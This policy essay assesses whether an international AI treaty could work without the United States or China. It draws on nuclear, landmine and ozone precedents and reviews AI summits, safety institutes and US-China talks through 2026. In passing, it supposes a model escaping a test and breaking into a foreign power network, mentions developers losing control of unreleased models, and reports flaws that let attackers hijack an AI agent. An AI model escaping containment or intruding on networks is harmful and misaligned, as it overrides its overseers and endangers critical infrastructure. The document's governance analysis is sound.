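The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons and promises them help with civilian nuclear energy. Ryan points out that governments designed it for rivals as well as friends, and both superpowers belonged from the start. France and China stayed out until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

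A capable country outside a treaty could do a lot of damage. China reportedly gave Pakistan a nuclear bomb design in the early 1980s, when China had no treaty obligation to refuse. A developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous AI model helps anyone who can download them, rather than a single country.

France and China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after the Cold War. It recognises any country that tested a bomb before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, so both could keep their arsenals. India first tested in 1974 and would have had to disarm to join. The US and China would probably be more willing to join an AI treaty that let the leading countries keep their most capable models, but countries slightly behind them would have the same grievance as India.

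India's first bomb used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common controls. France joined early, while still outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a country can help restrict supplies without accepting the treaty's other obligations. But exporters also relax their rules for friendly countries. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction at the urging of the United States.

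Rivals that join such groups can also obstruct them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes accusations that Russia blocked updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls on arms and technology with military uses. The group decides by consensus, so one member can block a change.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be as many as 25 by the 1970s. The treaty accounts for some of the difference, but so do American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

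Inspections under the treaty have sometimes failed. An Iranian opposition group, rather than inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and more inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018. Wasil and colleagues report that Iran kept to it at first but reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. Russia, China and the European signatories wanted to preserve the deal but couldn't make up for the loss of American sanctions relief.

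### Landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is the closest precedent for middle powers acting on their own. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, led the negotiations, and 122 countries signed that year. The United States, Russia and China stayed out.

For a long time even the United States mostly behaved like a member. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that it made no new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and supplied none to other countries until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. It also spent more on mine clearance than any other country. The treaty can't fully explain this restraint, because the American moratorium on exports began in 1992, five years before the treaty.

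Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the campaign against these weapons. The report still lists twelve countries outside the treaty as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines.

Some members left the mine ban treaty when a powerful non-member threatened them. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026, all citing the danger from Russia. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. In December 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the geographic limits on American use of mines and let commanders decide where to deploy some of the types that the treaty bans. After these withdrawals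 and a few countries joining, the treaty has 162 members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

Military need doesn't fully explain the withdrawals. In January 2024, Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving, and that December Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that there was no need to leave. Three months later, both countries' defence ministers recommended leaving. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) argues that the war in Ukraine has shown that mines are useful, because dense Russian minefields helped to blunt Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive.

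The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, doesn't let a member at war withdraw until the war ends. Ukraine, bound by this rule, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the other members say is not allowed. The rule also explains why the Baltic states, Finland and Poland left when they did. It was meant to keep members in the treaty during a crisis, but it encouraged these countries to leave while they still legally could.

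The MIRI draft treaty could have the same problem, because a departing member would have to give up its large chip clusters. A government that expected the AI race to resume might leave early, or never join, to avoid that requirement.

Landmines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). About half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty banning landmines. The ban has protected people much better in countries that accepted it than in those that didn't.

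### Who can stop a treaty from starting

Negotiators have chosen very different participation thresholds.

| Treaty | Who had to ratify | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation, 1968 | The same three and 40 others | 1970 |
| Montreal, 1987 | At least 11 parties with two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption | 1989 |
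| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | All of 44 named countries | Never |
| Kyoto, 1997 | 55 countries, including industrialised ones with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 2005 |
| Mine Ban, 1997 | Any 40 countries | 1999 |

Montreal's rule kept the treaty from taking effect until the countries responsible for most of the problem had joined. Kyoto's similar rule gave Russia great bargaining power. The United States had produced 36% of the industrialised countries' 1990 emissions, so once it dropped out, the others couldn't reach the 55% needed for the treaty to take effect without Russia's 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. India could have similar bargaining power over the middle-power AI treaty, whose population threshold is very hard to meet without India.

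The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was meant to end underground tests as well. Its negotiators wanted to include every country that might build a bomb, so they listed 44 countries with nuclear reactors and required all of them to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. At the end of 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, which had just revoked its own.

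The nuclear test ban has had some effect even though the treaty isn't in force. A worldwide network of detectors monitors for explosions, and in the 25 years after 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested nuclear weapons. But members can't demand an inspection of a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect. An AI agreement that couldn't take effect without the United States and China would run the same risk of being held up, while one that any 40 countries could start might not include any country that builds frontier AI.

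The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that full membership isn't enough either. It eventually included every major power but had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. In 2001 the United States rejected an inspection system meant to fix this, partly, Wasil and colleagues note, because inspectors might expose companies' proprietary information. The other countries could have gone ahead without the United States, but they would have opened their own laboratories to inspection without any right to see American ones. AI companies also guard their model weights and training methods closely, so they would probably raise the same objection.

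### When partial agreements worked

According to a footnote in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), an AI treaty that some countries stay out of would work only if those countries were cautious, behind in AI, deterred or otherwise blocked from harmful development.

The earlier treaties did best when the countries outside them were well behind, acted cautiously anyway, or could be held back by trade threats or supplier controls. France and China were well behind in nuclear testing in 1963. The United States was cautious about mines for some twenty years. South Korea could have made its own CFCs, but the threat to its exports deterred it. Supplier controls slowed some nuclear programmes, but India and Pakistan were determined enough to get around them.

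An AI treaty without the United States would currently fail this test. The United States is ahead, its safety rules for developers are voluntary, and no coalition could easily deter or block it. China is somewhat behind, but export controls only partly block it. A small state with a few thousand chips would be behind and fairly easy to block if China and the United States were members.

It also mattered whether members could see what outsiders were doing. Fallout from an atmospheric nuclear test drifts across borders, so other countries can detect it. In 2018 scientists found from air measurements that someone was still releasing a banned CFC, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. Countries can also spot large data centres abroad, but they can't see the training inside them.

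Partial success was worth having in most of these cases. Each ton of CFCs that Europe stopped using helped the ozone layer, whatever China did. Rules against AI misuse may work similarly, since each developer that protects its models leaves criminals with fewer to choose from. But if an uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere would be fatal, a treaty that only reduced the number of developers would leave everyone exposed to the rest.

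The record probably makes treaties look somewhat more effective than they are. Governments tend to sign treaties that require little of them, as Barrett's model predicts, and many countries that banned landmines had no pressing need for the weapons. The five European withdrawals are better evidence of what happens when compliance starts to seem dangerous, and the treaty failed to restrain those countries.

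### Why AI may be different

One objection to all these comparisons is that AI is far more valuable than anything governments have given up by treaty. American companies sold just over $500 million of CFCs in 1987, but the goods and services that involved CFCs were worth $28 billion, which is a fairer measure of what was at stake. Five American companies plan capital spending for 2026, much of it for AI, that is several times that $28 billion even after adjusting for inflation. Many governments also expect AI to decide future wars.

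Industry greatly overestimated the cost of replacing CFCs, so present claims that nobody can afford to limit AI deserve some suspicion. The closest substitute for riskier AI systems would be the tool AI that Tegmark favours. If it could do most of what customers want, giving up the riskier systems might cost companies less than they fear. But the leading companies are investing heavily in general-purpose systems, and a government hoping to dominate its rivals would consider a medical diagnosis tool a poor substitute.

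Pfluger argues that Montreal is a poor template even for other environmental treaties, because few problems allow such clear and affordable payments backed by a credible threat of sanctions. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Polluting the Protocol* (2024) puts the ozone fund's payments at $3.63 billion through 2021. That is a little over half of what Abecassis and colleagues expect a single leading training run to cost in 2028. Nobody has worked out what would compensate China or the United States for stopping. Sharing the benefits of AI might have to provide the incentive that cash provided in 1990.

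AI also changes faster. Members of the Montreal Protocol revised their limits every two or three years, which was quick for a treaty, but a limit on AI training revised at that pace would soon be far too loose.

Dangerous AI is also harder to count than mines or tons of CFCs, since a count of chips doesn't show how capable a model they can train. A factory that stops making CFCs stops adding to the problem, but nobody can take back a published model. Rules on AI would therefore have to take effect before a dangerous model spreads, and ozone negotiators never had such a strict deadline.

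Trade pressure may carry over better to AI. South Korea joined the ozone treaty because it needed foreign customers, even though it could have made its own supplies. Chip controls will weaken as Huawei's chips improve, but China will still want to sell goods abroad. A coalition could restrict imports of AI services, or perhaps of goods made with prohibited AI, though customs officers would find such goods much harder to identify than refrigerators containing CFCs. These restrictions would also hurt the coalition's members, and China could retaliate in ways that South Korea couldn't.

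MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) accepts that export controls and monitoring can borrow from nuclear non-proliferation but doubts that the analogy fits a halt. Non-proliferation keeps an existing weapon from spreading to more countries, while a halt would stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. The paper instead compares a halt to military alliances between rivals who faced a greater threat, such as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, or China's Nationalists and Communists against Japan.

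These alliances show that countries can cooperate despite deep distrust. But their members could see the enemy's armies, and the alliance between Washington and Moscow lasted only about four years, while a halt to superintelligence might have to last for decades. MIRI concedes that it is reasonable to object that the threat from AI is neither clear nor external, but expects the threat to become clearer with time. Churchill and Stalin became allies in 1941 only after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, and a government that waited for equally plain evidence about superintelligence might get it too late to act.

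## What AI diplomacy has achieved with and without Washington and Beijing

Governments have been negotiating about AI itself since 2023, in several forums. The United States and China both signed some of the resulting texts, only one of them signed others, and neither signed a few. These signatures matter only if a developer or an army then does something it wouldn't have done anyway, which is much harder to establish than who signed.

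### The military AI summits

In 2023, two middle powers, the Netherlands and South Korea, started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each of the three summits so far has ended with a non-binding document that countries could endorse. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes how the superpowers dropped out one after the other.

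| Summit | United States | China | Countries endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Yes | Yes | More than 50 |
| Seoul, 2024 | Yes | No | More than 60 |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | No | No | 35 at the close, later 45 |

Support grew in 2024 even though China had dropped out. After the United States also dropped out, support fell by about 40% on the closing-day count and by about a quarter on the later one. This looks like evidence that other countries follow Washington and pay little attention to Beijing.

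Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report from the closing day, reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending backed the declaration. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's foreign ministry, has 45 names. The later count is probably fairer, because governments often need time to approve a text at home.

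Even so, the three summits aren't a clean test, because other things changed at the same time. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears that Greenland might be annexed, as well as disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of big technology companies. A government worried about these tensions could have declined to sign even if it thought the document was useful. The summit also took place later than planned, and RSIS thinks some momentum was lost.

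The 2026 document was also more demanding. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. In Nordhaus's climate model, stricter terms attract fewer members, so support might have fallen somewhat even if both superpowers had signed.

Spain's list suggests another possible cause. Five EU members are missing from it: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. All but Slovakia border Russia and were leaving the landmine treaty at about the same time. Finland was an exception, since it was also leaving that treaty but endorsed the AI document. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. For countries next to Russia, that worry may have mattered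 more than the American absence.

The countries that signed accepted twenty principles. They affirmed that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and proper training. They also agreed to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide what to keep secret. An army that already tests its weapons and trains its soldiers could do all of this with little change.

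An expert commission had recommended stronger measures, including a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS reports that the 2026 document contains only two of the commission's five core recommendations and omits the nuclear one. The 2024 document, which the United States endorsed, did mention human control over nuclear weapons. So even with both superpowers absent, the other countries did not agree on anything stronger. France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, all on Spain's list, have nuclear weapons, and RSIS thinks no nuclear-armed state wants conditions on how it uses them.

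The superpowers' earlier endorsements hadn't achieved much either. The United States also launched its own declaration on military AI at the first summit. More than fifty countries joined it, though China did not, and it mostly restated policies the American armed forces already had. No government seems to have given up or redesigned a weapon because of any of these documents. The summits lost prestige and possibly some members when the superpowers left, but their departure didn't end any restraint that had clearly been working.

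### From Bletchley to New Delhi

A separate series of summits deals with civilian AI. It began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together but accepted no limits on development.

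| Summit | United States | China | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Frontier AI could be catastrophic, so countries should study the risks together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Didn't sign | Countries should agree on when a risk is too severe, and link their safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Didn't sign | Signed | AI should be inclusive, sustainable and trustworthy |
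| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Countries should spread AI's benefits and rely on voluntary measures |

The United States and China both signed the text with the plainest warning and the text that relied most on voluntary measures from industry, so their participation can't explain why one text was stronger than another. The hosts' interests and the change of government in Washington seem to have mattered more. France and India wanted to talk about investment and development, and US Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

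The Paris summit is the best evidence in this series of what happens when the United States stays out. About sixty countries signed without it, including China, France and India. They didn't use its absence to write stricter rules for frontier developers, the largest of which are nearly all American. Britain also refused to sign, partly because it thought the text did too little about national security. The New Delhi declaration a year later made the fewest demands on developers and had the most support, with endorsements from about ninety countries and organisations.

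The more practical results came from smaller groups and from companies. On the second day at Bletchley, a group of governments that didn't include China agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models before release. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later.

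By March 2025, about a dozen of the twenty companies had published a framework. Anthropic and OpenAI had written theirs before the Seoul summit, so the summit didn't prompt those. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first ones in the weeks around the Paris summit, the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. That timing is the best evidence from the summit series that diplomacy changed what developers did.

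The frameworks that a dozen companies have published are better evidence of what those companies have written than of how safe their models are. Each company chooses its own thresholds, decides whether it has crossed them, and can rewrite the framework later. Nobody can penalise a company that never publishes one. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original sixteen, was not among the dozen with a framework. In 2026 it let anyone download a model about as good at cyberattacks as one that Anthropic had withheld.

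China's government didn't sign the Seoul texts, but a Chinese company did. The American government signed both times that American companies made commitments. Companies in both countries were still free to ignore their commitments because neither country had a law that made them enforceable. Either government could have passed one without waiting for the other.

### The safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, at the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024, the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of these institutes in San Francisco. The other members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network is a coalition that includes one superpower, much like the one Amodei proposes, but its aims are far less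 ambitious.

Members have tested the same models together and compared their methods. This is useful because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they phrase the questions differently or give it different tools. Members have also tested models in languages other than English, where safeguards may work less well. But the network can't block a release or require a developer to hand over a model.

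The institutes have had more influence through separate agreements with companies. British and American staff tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. In 2025, American staff found flaws that could let an attacker hijack ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

This is a small case, but a developer clearly acted differently because a government had tested its product. That took skilled staff and a willing company, but not China's involvement. OpenAI also had a strong commercial reason to fix the problem, because customers don't want strangers controlling their computers. Nobody has yet tested what would happen if an institute found a danger that would take a year to fix.

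The network has also survived a change of American government, partly by becoming less focused on safety, at least in name. In 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network dropped "safety institutes" from its name that December and now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science. The United States remained a member. An administration that dislikes international rules can still accept shared measurement, because better tests help its companies and don't commit it to anything.

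China isn't a member. In February 2025 it introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing universities and research institutes and presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. So far the association has mostly represented China in discussions abroad, with no public record of testing frontier models before release. Domestic law does require Chinese developers to submit public chatbots for a government security assessment, but the assessment largely concerns what the chatbots say.

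The split makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Zhipu and OpenAI mean the same thing when each reports that a model is safe. American officials can download and test Chinese open-weight models, but no joint body tests both countries' unreleased models.

### A UN panel the United States voted against

The United Nations has gone furthest in acting against American wishes. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to set up the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The following February, the United States forced a recorded vote on appointing the panel's forty experts. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against, the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian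 nominee, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions.

The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The European Union, Canada, South Korea and the United Kingdom welcomed the panel anyway.

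The vote took place a week after the A Coruña summit, where only 35 countries endorsed a document on military AI that the United States declined to sign. The United States openly opposed the panel, yet 117 countries voted for it, so fear of annoying Washington probably doesn't explain all of the low number of endorsements in Spain. The panel may have been easier to support because appointing experts places no limits on anyone's army. Developing countries also had something to gain. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, said developing countries should have a fair part in shaping how the world governs AI.

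The panel couldn't have done much harm to American interests. It reviews existing research and has no power to make companies reveal anything. Its figures on computing power, for instance, came from a public dataset that was more than a year old. A panel with American support might have got better data, but only if the US government had been willing to press its companies for it.

The first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, also imposed no obligations, so no frontier developer had to change a training run or delay a release. Governments emphasized capacity-building, which China's representative had urged the panel in February to treat as a "core issue". Poorer countries might eventually get training and computing power out of this.

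In separate UN work on military AI, the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored General Assembly resolutions in 2024 and 2025, partly to bring ideas from their summits to countries that hadn't attended. The 2025 resolution called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026. RSIS considers this UN work an addition to the summits rather than a competitor. Middle powers can therefore keep a subject on the agenda without either superpower's help, though they haven't been able to turn the discussion into limits on military AI.

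### What Biden and Xi agreed about nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise publicly in 2022, so it required nothing new from American forces, but it was a new public position for China. Outsiders cannot tell whether China's armed forces had to change any plans, but there was no sign that either country had intended to let a machine decide.

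The promise also leaves out much of what could go wrong. An AI system analysing radar and satellite data might wrongly warn a president that missiles were on their way. If the president, with ten minutes to respond, ordered a strike, a human would have made the decision, as both countries promised, but the AI's mistake would have caused the war. Neither government can inspect the other's warning systems to see how much they rely on AI.

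The two governments have been less willing to accept a similar proposal from other countries. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. A private understanding between two leaders gives other countries no standing to complain if either leader breaks it, which may be part of its appeal.

### The 2026 dialogue

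*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials argued that such talks would also give Washington useful insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Beijing can hope to learn the same about the United States, and if both sides come mainly to gather information, neither has much reason to be frank.

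Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries held the first round of these talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. At the end of the visit, they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House said both countries had also agreed to use "super intelligence", its new name for all AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and the Chinese one still calls the technology AI.

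The incident channel is probably the most useful thing the two governments have agreed on. If an American company's model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might think the US government had attacked them. A quick call explaining what had happened, and how to stop it, could prevent retaliation. Scher and colleagues put secure lines of this kind near the start of their plan.

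But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The American government also has to learn about an incident before it can warn Beijing. Under the White House accord with American developers, the new safety reports go to company boards, so officials might find out late.

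CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the Trump-Xi summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

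Some developers slowed down that month, but not because of the summit. ABC News reports that Amodei had announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic and that Altman had scaled back development at OpenAI. Both acted before Xi arrived, without a promise from China or an order from their own government, so they are free to speed up again.

### What November produced

The governments had said the next exchange would take place in November. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would let the two countries share ways of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could start to close the gap between China and the network of institutes. A shared test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon would be useful to both countries, although its questions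 would be dangerous to share.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he described the agreement accurately, it goes well beyond the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons.

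The Chinese account is more cautious. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but mentions no agreement about military use. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate exchange they had promised for November or the leaders' meeting replaced it.

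Bessent also described the agreement as a rule that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. How much the rule covers depends largely on what counts as "major". A general who ordered a thousand drones into the air would satisfy it, even if the drones then picked every target themselves. The twenty principles from A Coruña cover more details, such as testing and chains of command, but the two strongest military powers haven't endorsed them.

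The two countries' rivalry continued that week. On the day of the meeting, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to restrict the advanced chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

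Neither the September announcement nor Bessent's account of November contains any request for companies to slow down, submit models for testing or report accidents. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects the two leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A published list of the incidents each side must report would be a fairly modest result, but American and Chinese developers would then have to start reporting those incidents to their governments.

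## What open and democratic alliances mean for who joins and which rules are agreed

The United States and China are negotiating with each other while each recruits countries into its own group. American officials talk about free nations and trusted partners, and Chinese officials talk about including the developing world. A government deciding which group to join will often hear the words "open" and "democratic", but it can learn little from them about the rules it would have to follow.

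### What the two words can mean

A country can easily be open in one sense but not in others. In an open society, people can criticise the government and organise against it. An alliance has open membership if any country that accepts the rules can join. Open markets let foreign companies compete, and anyone can download an open-weight model. Chinese developers publish some of the best open-weight models, while their government censors the press. Amodei's proposed coalition would consist of open societies but close the chip trade to its adversaries.

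"Democratic" may describe how an alliance's members govern themselves, what their rules protect, or how they make those rules. The UN General Assembly is democratic in the sense that every country gets one vote, although many of the governments voting never face a real election. A group made up only of democracies could still let its strongest member write every rule.

The G7's *2021 Open Societies Statement* mixes several of these meanings in two pages. The G7 leaders signed it with Australia, India, South Korea and South Africa, and said they led over half of the people who live in democracies. They promised to protect free speech and fair elections, based their shared economic model on open markets, and wanted an "open and inclusive rules-based international order". They also wanted new technologies to reflect their values and respect human rights. These aims were easier to combine in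 2021, more than a year before the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips.

The democracies still disagreed about internet shutdowns. Earlier drafts condemned them outright, but negotiators softened the wording to get India's signature, according to Digital Watch's *G7 signs Open Societies Statement on freedom of expression*. The final text objects only to "politically motivated" shutdowns, which leaves room for a government to cut off the internet and cite public order, as India's has often done.

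American officials have since changed their vocabulary. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, which seven countries signed in December 2025, never mentions democracy, human rights or openness, and refers instead to trusted partners, trusted networks and a trusted group of AI developers. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 countries signed in June 2026, uses "trusted" six times and "open" once, in a passage supporting both open and closed-source models. It does list the rule of law among the signatories' shared values, along with entrepreneurship and innovation.

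Officials have kept more of the older language about democracy in their speeches. When India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, spoke of "two great democracies" and of technologies controlled by free nations, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit*. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies, joined the same year.

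"Trusted" is a more flexible condition than "democratic". Outsiders can check whether a country holds fair elections, but each government decides for itself whom it trusts and can change its mind.

### What four groups have adopted

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped draft it. Governments that ratify it must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks and, where appropriate, require tests before a system's first use. They must also consider whether to ban uses incompatible with those values.

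The treaty does much less about the dangers of frontier AI. It doesn't cover national defence, and governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also mostly leaves out research on systems that aren't yet available for use, even though a developer might first lose control of a model at that stage. Each government can choose whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or deal with them in some other way.

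The treaty enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. Andorra, Iceland, Moldova, Norway and San Marino, all early signatories, could bring it into force on their own.

The G7 went further on frontier AI in 2023, but only with voluntary rules for companies. Under the code of conduct produced by its Hiroshima process, developers should test advanced systems, including with outside experts, reduce the risks they find, and avoid developing or deploying systems in ways that create unacceptable dangers. In May 2026 officials updated the framework companies use to report their compliance. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders left the Hiroshima process out of their texts at Évian a month later. The leaders' most detailed commitments on AI concerned children, including chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age and joint measures against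 AI-generated sexual abuse material.

Pax Silica and the 35-country statement deal mainly with supplying and selling AI. The Pax Silica declaration covers minerals, energy, chips, data centres and frontier models. Its signatories promise to cooperate against unfair trade and to protect sensitive technology. The 35-country statement adds support for "pro-growth" regulation and joint exports of AI. China's World AI Cooperation Organization puts more weight on developing countries' access to AI.

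| Group | Members | Binding force | Safety testing | Limits on dangerous development | Supply chains | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 46 European states, the EU and 11 others drafted it | Binding on those that ratify | Before first use, where appropriate | Members must consider banning some uses | Not covered | Most other countries need a unanimous invitation |
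| G7 | Seven democracies, plus the EU | Voluntary | Hiroshima code asks companies to test | Code asks companies to avoid unacceptable risks | A main topic at Évian | Fixed membership, with invited guests |
| Pax Silica and the AI opportunity statement | 24 and 35 signatories in June 2026 | Not binding | None | None | Main subject | None in either text, but a draft letter would add it |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founders in July 2026, 38 by November | Treaty sets up an organisation | Safety is a general aim | None announced | Stresses access to technology | At least one member is also in Pax Silica |

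None of the four groups requires a developer to stop a dangerous training run. Only the Council of Europe's treaty has binding rules on testing, and it is weakest on unreleased models. The Hiroshima code covers those models better, but it is voluntary.

### How democratic Pax Silica's members are

The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index scores countries from 0 to 10 on elections, civil liberties, political participation and the functioning of government. Pax Silica's 24 signatories in June 2026 were 23 countries and the European Union. The 2024 index classifies the countries as follows.

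| Class in the index | Pax Silica countries |
|---|---|
| Full democracy | Australia, Costa Rica, Finland, Germany, Greece, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom |
| Flawed democracy | Argentina, Chile, India, Israel, Panama, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, the United States |
| Part democratic, part authoritarian | El Salvador |
| Authoritarian | Kazakhstan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates |

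So 19 of the 23 are democracies of some kind, though the total depends on the index. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, classes India and Singapore as electoral autocracies, meaning they hold elections but lack other conditions for democracy. India's government rejects that label. On either count, Pax Silica is mostly democratic, but democracy clearly isn't a condition of joining.

Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports criticism that the group leaves out Canada and Mexico. Canada and Taiwan are both full democracies in the index, but Taiwan could only endorse the principles in a separate statement.

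The membership reflects what each country can supply more than whether it is a democracy. According to Fortune (2025), a researcher at the National University of Singapore said the United States had chosen Japan and South Korea for their chip industries and Australia for its minerals. He said Britain brought influence over standards and close intelligence ties, while Israel brought AI and defence technology. He put both the Netherlands, a full democracy, and the United Arab Emirates, an absolute monarchy, in an "outer ring" of contributors.

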